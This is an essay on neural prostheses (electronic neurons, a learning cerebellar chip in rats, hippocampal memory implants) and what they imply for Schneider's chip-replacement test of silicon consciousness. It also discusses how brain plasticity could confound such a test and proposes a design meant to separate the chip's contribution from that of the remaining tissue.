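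Abarbanel and Selverston don't say how quickly the rhythm returned. The lobster circuit can also recover from some injuries unaided, but this takes days. In *Transition to Endogenous Bursting After Long-Term Decentralization Requires De Novo Transcription*, Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (2000) report that the circuit falls silent when researchers cut the nerve that brings it chemical signals from neighbouring clusters of neurons. A similar rhythm returns after three to four days. A drug that blocks the first step in making new proteins prevented this recovery when given at the time of the cut. The two recoveries aren't directly comparable, because no neuron was missing in that experiment, but an electronic neuron that works by exchanging current doesn't need new proteins before it can start.

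The San Diego team planned to replace the neurons one at a time later. That would be a small version of Chalmers's thought experiment, except that the lobster circuit can't report anything, and few people would expect 14 stomach neurons to have experiences.

Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003), in *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech*, built an electronic stand-in for a neuron that responds to pressure on the leech's skin. They stimulated the real neuron and the device in turn and recorded from a cell that normally receives the neuron's signals. After they tuned the device, the receiving cell fired the same number of spikes at the same times in both cases. When they altered the receiving cell's voltage, its responses to the neuron and to the device changed in similar ways. The device was functionally equivalent to the neuron at this one connection, as measured by the number and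 timing of spikes.

The review *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes a circuit closer to perception, built by Le Masson and colleagues. They connected artificial neurons to living ones from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. Inhibition within this hybrid circuit could block signals on their way to the cortex, much as happens in sleep. The hybrid reproduced part of the route to visual experience, but no animal used it to see.

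### A synthetic cerebellum

In the lobster experiments, a fixed device worked because people had fitted it to the tissue. An international group that included Bamford built an artificial circuit that did its own learning. It took the place of a small part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time movements.

The task was eye-blink conditioning. A rat hears a sound, and 300 milliseconds later a puff of air hits the skin near its eye. After several hundred repetitions, a normal rat starts to blink before the puff arrives. If the sound then keeps coming without the puff, the learned blink disappears.

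Signals about the sound reach the cerebellum through the pontine nuclei, and signals about the puff through the inferior olive. Both reach Purkinje cells, which normally suppress the cerebellum's output. When the two signals repeatedly arrive together, the synapses that carry the sound signal weaken. The Purkinje cells then stop firing soon after the sound, which lets the cerebellum trigger the blink.

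The artificial circuit imitates this with a single adjustable number, *w*, which represents the strength of a synapse:

- **Inputs.** Electrodes record from the pontine nuclei and the inferior olive, and the circuit detects the sound and the puff from this activity.
- **Learning rule.** If both arrive together, *w* goes down. If the sound arrives without the puff, *w* goes up.
- **Output.** Each sound starts a signal that begins at a height set by *w* and gradually falls. When it drops below a threshold, the circuit stimulates the facial nucleus, which makes the eye blink.

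A smaller *w* means that the signal starts lower and reaches the threshold sooner, so the blink comes earlier. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, give settings for a software version in which the signal falls from *w* to half of *w* over 350 milliseconds and the threshold is 0.2. If it falls at a steady rate, then:

delay before the blink = 700 × (1 − 0.2 ÷ *w*) milliseconds

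At the starting value of 0.5, the signal never falls to 0.2, so the rat doesn't blink. At 0.4, the signal reaches the threshold only at the very end, too late to anticipate the puff. At 0.25, the delay is 140 milliseconds, which matches the average Herreros and colleagues report for well-timed blinks.

They tested this version in one rat. The first well-timed blink came on the 118th pairing of sound and puff, and the blinks died out when the puffs stopped. But background activity in the inferior olive happened to rise during training and fall afterwards, and they warn that this drift alone could have produced some of the effect.

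In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (2015), Hogri, Bamford and colleagues then put a similar model on a chip that Bamford had designed and connected the chip to three more rats.

| Rat | Sounds detected | Puffs detected | First blink | Blink rate late in training | After the puffs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 93% | Trial 53 | 45% | Last blink on 5th sound |
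| B | 40% | 29% | Trial 56 | 23% | Last blink on 17th sound |
| C | 55% | 43% | Trial 17 | 50% | Some blinks continued |

Normal rats don't blink on every trial either, so the blink rates are less disappointing than they look. Rat A had the best signals and gave the clearest learning curve. In rat C, the chip often detected puffs that hadn't happened, so it learned too fast and the rat blinked too early. As with cochlear implants, signal quality limited what could be learned, although here the chip was learning instead of the brain.

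The rats were under deep anaesthesia, which prevents this kind of learning in the living cerebellum. They never blinked unless the chip stimulated them. Hogri and colleagues can't exclude some plasticity in the brain areas they recorded from, but they found no steady change in how well the chip detected the sounds and puffs, so such plasticity seems unlikely to explain the results. Bamford writes that in the earlier experiment on one rat, the synthetic part "became the substrate of a learnt response".

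Function didn't return at once in these rats, because the chip needed dozens of trials to learn. Dobkin's delay, by contrast, came mainly from his brain's learning.

The chip is much simpler than the circuit it replaces. It has one adjustable synapse, whereas a rat's cerebellum may use hundreds of thousands for the same task. It controls only when a blink happens, not how strong it is. The researchers set it to learn within about 60 trials, several times faster than a real rat. Anaesthesia had only disabled the living circuit, so nobody knows how the chip would perform in an awake animal with a damaged cerebellum.

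The rats were under anaesthesia, which makes it clear which part did the learning but also means they were presumably not conscious. Even in an awake rat, the chip might not have replaced anything that supports consciousness, because people with severe damage to the cerebellum have trouble with movement and timing but still see, hear and feel.

### Memory prostheses

Researchers have tested hippocampal prostheses in awake animals and people. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps form new memories. Signals pass from one of its areas, CA3, to another, CA1, and the prostheses use a mathematical model of this transmission.

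Bamford describes a 2011 experiment in which Theodore Berger and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocked this pathway, and the rats could no longer do a memory task. The prosthesis recorded from CA3, calculated what CA1 should receive and stimulated CA1 accordingly, and the rats could do the task again. This comes closer than the lobster or cerebellum experiments to replacing a working part in a conscious animal. But the researchers had fitted the prosthesis's model to signals recorded while the pathway still worked, and the model didn't change with experience.

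Hogri and colleagues compare the two kinds of device to two kinds of amnesia. A fixed model like Berger's can preserve a skill the animal has already learned but can't acquire a new one. Their own chip can learn, but it starts with none of the individual's memories. Thesea, the woman whose surgeons replace her nervous system piece by piece, would need implants that could both preserve what she had learned and learn new things. Her surgeons would also have to record each part of her brain before the disease reached it.

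In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a similar model in people. The model predicted CA1 firing from CA3 firing, and electrodes delivered the predicted pattern to each patient's hippocampus in real time. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 percent over baseline.

A later study gave more mixed results. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested 14 adults with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. They recorded each person's neurons while the person viewed pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and derived a fixed four-second pattern of pulses for each category. They then delivered the matching pattern while the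 person studied new pictures, and later tested which pictures the person recognised.

Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered losses by almost two to one. In people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9% of the combinations changed, and improvements outnumbered losses by more than four to one. Roeder and colleagues say that the patterns were not very accurate and need to improve before the benefit can be consistent.

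These patients didn't spend months getting used to the device. In Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Roeder says that most such interfaces have "relied on the brain figuring out how to deal with input", while his team tries to match what the brain is already doing. The model is fitted to the brain, and any benefit comes from stimulation during the session.

But the human devices assist the hippocampus rather than replace it. The 2018 model needed input from living CA3 neurons, and in both studies the pulses went into living tissue, which still had to form the memory and pass it on. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* says a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus and related areas as well as bypass the damage. More recently, *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls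 memory devices "still largely exploratory". It describes a circuit by Gerasimova and colleagues that joins two electronic neurons through a memristor and can adapt its stimulation as signals pass through. This circuit is a step towards a memory device with some plasticity of its own, but it is not yet a replacement for a hippocampus.

Even if an implant replaced the whole hippocampus, the living brain might still produce most of experience. Surgery in 1953 removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides. He could form few lasting memories afterwards, but he remained awake, talkative and able to perceive the world.

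### Function without experience

The synthetic cerebellum shows that adaptation can happen outside living tissue. The rats' association between the sound and the puff was stored in a voltage on a chip, and it changed with experience under a rule the chip applied by itself. This removes what would otherwise be a good reason to think artificial parts must always depend on tissue to do the difficult work. The chip also avoids, on a very small scale, the problem Cao raises for fixed replacement parts, which stop matching a neuron as soon as the neuron would have changed.

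The experiment gives neither people who think consciousness needs living tissue nor functionalists much reason to change their view of consciousness. Bekkers and Ciaunica already allow for function without experience, so they would expect that a chip could make an unconscious rat blink on cue. Functionalists would expect it too, since few of them think that one adjustable synapse is enough for a mind.

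But defenders of living tissue who dismiss the chip's learning as mere function can't then treat the brain's learning as evidence of experience. If a circuit can learn without experiencing anything, then learning isn't a sign of experience. The fact that Dobkin's brain did most of the learning is then no reason to think that his brain, and not his implant, produces his experience of hearing.

They might answer that learning matters only in cells that maintain themselves. That would exclude the chip, but then self-maintenance would be what mattered. Dobkin's neurons were maintaining themselves just as well on the day his audiologist switched the implant on, before any of the learning had happened.

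## What a replacement test would need to rule out

The synthetic cerebellum performed a function that probably involves no conscious experience, in rats that were presumably unconscious. A more telling experiment would use a chip to replace brain tissue that is involved in conscious experience, in someone who is awake and can report any change. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test of this kind.

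### The Chip Test

Schneider (2016) sets her test in 2045, at a company that gradually replaces parts of ageing brains with microchips. The customer stays awake while surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If the chip can't support that aspect, the customer will probably notice a loss, such as a gap in the visual field.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe the procedure in more detail:

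1. Suppress the activity of one small region of the brain.
2. Let a chip receive the signals that would have entered the region, and send signals on to the areas the region normally supplies.
3. Ask the person to introspect. Is any of their experience missing or different?
4. If so, stop. If not, keep the chip and move on to the next region, until chips have replaced the whole brain.

Schneider would take a complete pass as good reason to think that such chips can support consciousness, though only in a system with the right organisation. She expects real chips to be cruder than the original tissue in some ways or faster in others, whereas Chalmers assumes that each chip matches the neurons it replaces exactly.

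A failure is harder to interpret because engineers may have left out some feature of the original tissue, as Schneider and Mandik (2018) point out in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*. Schneider and Mandik would count many years of failure as some evidence against consciousness in silicon, but not proof. Schneider goes a little further in *Artificial You*, a video about her book of that name. She imagines chip designers giving up after ten years and calls this strong evidence that machines made of the same materials as the chips aren't conscious.

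A reader of her 2016 post suggested another way a good chip could fail. Suppose surgeons used a piece of a friend's brain instead of a chip. That tissue can support experience, but the experience might not become part of the patient's own, and the patient would then report a loss. Schwitzgebel, who hosted the post, agreed but didn't think this necessarily invalidated the test.

### Why a report made partway may be no better

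Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that a pass shouldn't convince the skeptics the test is meant for. They call the person before surgery r₀ and the fully artificial brain rₙ, with r₁, r₂ and so on in between. The skeptics wouldn't believe rₙ if it claimed to be conscious, because they suspect that silicon could produce the same words without any experience. But the stage just before rₙ differs from it by only one chip, so the skeptics need a reason to trust the earlier reports, and Udell and Schwitzgebel don't think Schneider gives one.

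In a deliberately simple model of introspection, the brain has a module that detects what someone is experiencing by sending queries to other regions and reading the replies. Region B normally hosts the experience of thirst. A chip now does region B's work, and because it copies the region's signals well, it also sends the usual reply to the query. After careful introspection, the person concludes that they still feel thirsty, but they would conclude this whether or not the chip supported any experience of thirst.

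In Udell and Schwitzgebel's example, the false belief is a side effect of ordinary good engineering, and nobody intends to deceive anyone. Schneider had instead considered chips that engineers design to make people believe they have experiences that they don't. She thought these chips would be expensive to make and easy to know about.

Some philosophers think that genuine introspection can't be wrong, because a judgement such as "I'm feeling this" contains the experience itself. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that the person with the chip may then not be introspecting at all, only doing something that seems the same from the outside. They also write that "Gradualness is no assurance against error", and that replacing the brain slowly can even make a mistake easier.

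A replacement test has what critics call an audience problem. People who already believe silicon can support consciousness don't need the test, and people sceptical enough to want it shouldn't find a pass convincing.

Schneider and Mandik suggest that a chip without experience would somehow signal to the rest of the brain that something was wrong, as happens after many brain injuries. If so, the chip wouldn't be functionally equivalent to the tissue, and the person could notice. This answer is reasonable for someone who thinks silicon can't fully do the tissue's job. It doesn't help someone who thinks silicon could do the whole job and still lack experience, which is the worry that led Schneider to propose the test. The test can detect that a chip lacks experience only if that lack changes the signals the chip sends.

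### How plasticity could mislead the test

Udell and Schwitzgebel don't discuss plasticity, which adds problems that would arise even if everyone's reports were accurate.

Suppose a chip replaces tissue that carries the experience of colour on the left side of someone's visual field. On the first day, everything on the left looks grey. Six months later, the person truthfully reports that the colour is back. The chip may now be carrying that experience, or the remaining tissue may have reorganised to produce it without the chip. A replacement test would need to rule out the second possibility, because the chip would then pass without contributing to the experience.

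A replacement test could also give a false failure. Dobkin could make little sense of his implant's signals at first. If the brain needs months to make use of a new chip, a test on the first day could show a loss of experience even though the chip can carry it.

Changing the day of the test doesn't solve both problems. Testing early leaves little time for takeover but also little time for the brain to get used to the chip, and testing late allows more time for both.

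A replacement test would also need to rule out errors of memory. If surgeons replaced a small region every few months for ten years, each loss might be too slight to notice, and the person's idea of normal could shift along with the experience. The women in the Dorman study came to call their implants normal although the sound had hardly improved. Someone whose experience of colour had faded over a decade might likewise say that colours looked the same as always.

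### How injured brains recover

A false pass is a serious possibility only if remaining tissue can restore a lost experience. The best evidence comes from brain injuries.

Silvanto and Rees (2011), in the collection *Consciousness and Neural Plasticity*, describe a boy who had a stroke on both sides of the visual cortex at age two and a half. At first he seemed completely blind, and he recognised his family by touch and sound. Eighteen months later he could reach for small objects, name colours and recognise relatives in photographs. By the age of six his visual acuity was normal, although he still had a gap in the upper part of his visual field and trouble with complex spatial tasks.

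If surgeons had put a chip in the damaged area soon after the stroke, they would probably have credited the chip with his recovery. His brain scan suggested that some of his primary visual cortex had survived, which may have helped, and he was very young. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* mentions a man who had above-average language at 26, although surgeons had removed the left half of his brain when he was five. Adults usually recover less, as the aphasia cases show, so the risk of a false pass depends partly on the patient's age.

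Jesper Mogensen (2011), in *Reorganization of the injured brain*, tries to explain how a function can return when the tissue that performed it does not. (He is a neuroscientist, and a different person from the philosopher who compares the brain to a bronze statue.) His account has three levels:

- An elementary function is a simple piece of information processing that a small local circuit performs. If the circuit dies, the brain loses that elementary function for good.
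- A strategy is a combination of many elementary functions, spread across the brain. Most strategies come from learning.
- A surface phenomenon is what other people can observe or the person can experience, such as finding the way home or recognising a face.

An injury destroys some elementary functions and so breaks every strategy that relied on them. The brain then tries the strategies it still has. If none of them works, it uses feedback from practice to combine the surviving elementary functions in a new way. The person may eventually do the task as well as before, but by a different method.

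One of his experiments tested this in rats that had to find a hidden target in a water maze. Rats with a damaged hippocampus did much worse at first, but after about a month of training they did as well as healthy rats. This recovery depended on the prefrontal cortex. Yet rats that had lost both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex also recovered fully, in about the same time, apparently by using the parietal cortex. All of them swam to the target equally well, but the rats using the prefrontal cortex seemed to know where it was, while those using the parietal cortex apparently did not.

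These different ways of achieving the same performance are an example of degeneracy. Mogensen adds that the performances may only look the same because nobody has examined them closely enough. Mogensen and Overgaard (2017) extend the account to consciousness in *Reorganization of the Connectivity between Elementary Functions*. They warn that when an injured person performs as well as a healthy one, people can easily conclude wrongly that both are doing the same thing.

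On another account, healthy tissue takes on the lost computation itself. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) points out that repurposed tissue should then get worse at its old work. Jesper Mogensen's account doesn't require this decline, because each surviving circuit does what it did before but in combination with different circuits. His account also fits Makin and Krakauer's view that tissue doesn't acquire new functions. A false pass therefore requires only that the remaining tissue somehow restores the person's experience of colour, or produces something they would describe in the same words, even if no tissue takes on a new function.

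### How quickly the rest of the brain compensates

Compensation sometimes begins within minutes, so even a test on the first day might not avoid it. O'Shea, Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2007), in *Functionally specific reorganization in human premotor cortex*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area on the left side of the brain that helps people choose between actions. Eleven volunteers received the pulses for 15 minutes and then did a choice task in a brain scanner.

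Their performance didn't change, but the matching area on the right became more active when they had to choose an action, though not when they merely carried one out. When the researchers disrupted the right side as well, performance suffered, because the right side had been compensating.

This shows, on a small scale, how a replacement test could give a false pass. If a chip had been in the left side during the scan, the volunteers' normal performance would have seemed to show that the chip worked, even if it hadn't.

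Kornysheva and Schubotz (2011), in *Impairment of Auditory-Motor Timing and Compensatory Reorganization after Ventral Premotor Cortex Stimulation*, found a brief impairment before the recovery. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt a nearby area in 16 volunteers who tapped a finger in time with drum rhythms. Accuracy fell only in the first five minutes of the 20-minute task. The matching area on the other side of the brain became more active, but that increase didn't predict who coped well. The people who coped best had the largest increase in cerebellar activity. The effect of the pulses may also have been wearing off, so compensation needn't explain the whole recovery.

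Some backup routes may not need even a few minutes to start working. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (2021) describes a computer model in which a less precise system for repeating words began to compensate almost as soon as the main one failed. It reached about 51% accuracy after about 400 attempts. A model can't show how fast real brains compensate, but this result is a reason not to rely on speed alone.

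These studies measured actions and words rather than experiences. Whether a lost colour could return within minutes by the same means is unknown.

### A design that separates the chip from the tissue

A replacement test would first need to choose a region that carries experience and doesn't merely feed the regions that do. Otherwise the chip, like a cochlear implant, would only supply input to the living tissue that carries the experience. The primary visual cortex shows how hard it is to tell which kind of region is which. Damage to it causes blindness, but Silvanto and Rees think this may be because it supplies most of the input to other visual areas, which can't respond normally without it. They note that brain stimulation has produced visual experiences in people without a working primary visual cortex.

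That suggests a preliminary check in which researchers suppress the candidate region and stimulate the areas it supplies. If the person still has the experience, the region was only supplying input for it. If they don't, the region is a better candidate, although the stimulation may just have been too crude.

Next, the chip should match the region's signals so closely that the rest of the brain does not need to adapt. Engineers could run the chip alongside the living region for weeks, with the chip's outputs disconnected, and adjust it until both gave the same outputs for the same inputs. The San Diego team took a broadly similar approach when it tuned its electronic neuron to the lobster's cells. Nobody can yet do this for a region of human cortex.

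The central part of the test would compare three conditions:

| Condition | Living region | Chip | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | Off | Shows what the person usually experiences |
| Both off | Off | Off | Shows what the remaining tissue can do alone |
| Chip only | Off | On | Shows what the chip adds |

The "both off" condition matters most. If colour survives when the region and the chip are both off, the remaining tissue can produce it, so its presence with the chip on is not evidence that the chip can. Schneider's procedure does not include this condition.

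Each condition should last a few seconds, which is long enough to notice a missing colour but leaves little time for compensation. The long trains of magnetic pulses that O'Shea and colleagues used wouldn't work, because their effects can last 20 minutes or more. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a better switch, imagined for a separate thought experiment, in which modified synapses are blocked only while a light is on.

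Short periods also make the person rely less on memory, since they compare experiences seconds apart, as implant users with one healthy ear do. A computer should choose the order at random, so that neither the person nor the researcher knows when the chip is on. Someone who is just guessing has about a 2% chance of correctly telling the chip from the living region in 15 or more of 20 tries.

Participants should also rate how clear each experience was, not only report whether they had it. Mogensen and Overgaard describe GR, a patient with damage to the visual cortex who was expected to show blindsight. When tested with a graded scale, GR responded only to things GR was at least faintly conscious of. A yes-or-no question could miss a faint experience that survived, or a small loss of clarity.

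Meanwhile, researchers would record from the rest of the brain to look for compensation. *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury* (2017) asks how anyone can know that one region has acquired another's function. Extra activity alone isn't enough to show this. O'Shea and colleagues went further by disrupting the area that had become more active. The same step would work here. If disrupting some other area makes the colour disappear when the chip is on but not when the living region is on, that area is probably compensating.

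*Using a combination of fMRI and anterior temporal lobe rTMS* (2015) found that only regions already involved in the task compensated for disrupted word meaning. Such regions would be sensible places to start looking for compensation, but Kornysheva and Schubotz's result with the cerebellum is a reason to record as widely as possible.

Finally, the person would live with the chip for some months, with the living region suppressed, and then repeat all three conditions. This would reveal slow losses and give the brain time to adapt to any mismatch the engineers had missed. It would also make takeover most likely, so the "both off" condition would be even more important than on the first day. The chip would have to keep changing as the living region would have changed, for the reasons Cao gives. Long suppression might also damage the region, which would make the normal condition a poorer standard.

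The retest should cover many tasks. Jesper Mogensen reports that rats with one kind of brain damage failed a memory task in a T-shaped maze but showed no impairment on a formally equivalent task in a test chamber. A person with a chip might similarly name colours perfectly but be unable to imagine them.

### What each result would mean

The positions on adaptation lead to different expectations. In the table, "loss" means that the person reports a missing or weaker experience.

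| Result | Adaptation supports artificial parts | Adaptation shows that tissue is essential | Adaptation leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only: no loss, then or months later. Both off: loss each time | Expects this from a good chip | Expects this only if a chip can copy the signals without the experience | Allows it, and agrees that learning can't explain it |
| Chip only: loss at first, none after months. Both off: still a loss | Expects this from a poorly matched chip that the brain learns to use | Expects this, and says that the tissue learned to use the chip's signals | Expects this on either view of silicon |
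| Chip only: loss at first, none after months. Both off: no loss any more | Allows it, but can't credit the chip | Expects this, because the remaining tissue has taken over | Treats it as evidence of takeover, not evidence about silicon |
| Chip only: lasting loss, with one chip after another | Expects this only if engineers keep missing something | Expects this if missing experience changes the signals | Treats it as some evidence against silicon |

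In both the second and third rows, the person with the chip on reports a loss at first that later disappears. An ordinary implant study would record only this improvement. Switching both parts off shows whether the brain still depends on the chip.

Even when it does, as in the second row, the chip may only be sending signals to tissue that has learned to produce the experience. Adaptation would then be as ambiguous as it is for cochlear implants. The design is therefore meant to make learning unnecessary.

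We would learn more from a lasting loss, particularly if measurements had found no difference between the chip's signals and those of the brain region it replaced. Something must have caused the person to report the loss, so the chip must have differed from the tissue in a way the measurements missed. Finding that difference would be valuable, because it might be a slow electrical rhythm of the kind Godfrey-Smith emphasises, which engineers could try to add to the next chip, or something only living cells can do.

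The result in the first row would be the most impressive because it would show that an artificial part can do the job of tissue that normally carries experience, without learning or takeover. For anyone who doubts silicon because they believe no chip could do this job, it would be strong evidence, much like the single telling result in the earlier Bayesian example.

### Why the reports still matter

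The first row would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks a chip could do the job without having the experience. The better the chip matches the region, the more certain it is that the rest of the brain will receive its usual signals and produce its usual reports. Removing the need for learning deals with the confound, but it also makes a report of "no change" almost inevitable, so Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection applies just as strongly to the improved test.

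Gidon and colleagues' thought experiment shows how a report could occur without its usual cause. Researchers record every electrical pulse in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to say so. Later, with no light, they force each neuron to repeat the same pulses. Her finger presses the button again because the neurons that control it are firing, and it would do so whether or not she saw green. A person with a chip is much less constrained, since the rest of their brain works normally. But their neurons also produce the report in response to signals, and the chip supplies the same signals as the tissue it replaced.

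Switching back to the living region wouldn't settle the matter either. The person could try to remember whether the colour had been there a few seconds earlier, but the memory would come from the signals the chip had sent. In the comments on Schneider's post, Schwitzgebel suspects that noticing a loss as it happens and remembering it afterwards raise much the same problem.

Reports can still be useful evidence. People rely on one another's reports all the time, and a chip that passed every comparison would put more pressure on sceptics to say what they think is missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel also see a more modest use for gradual replacement, as a check that a chip has the right internal organisation and not just the right behaviour. That would matter to supporters of integrated information theory, for example, who already have a view about which kind of organisation consciousness requires.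 Someone without such a view would still need a reason to think that the person's report depends on the experience itself, and not only on the signals that usually go with it.
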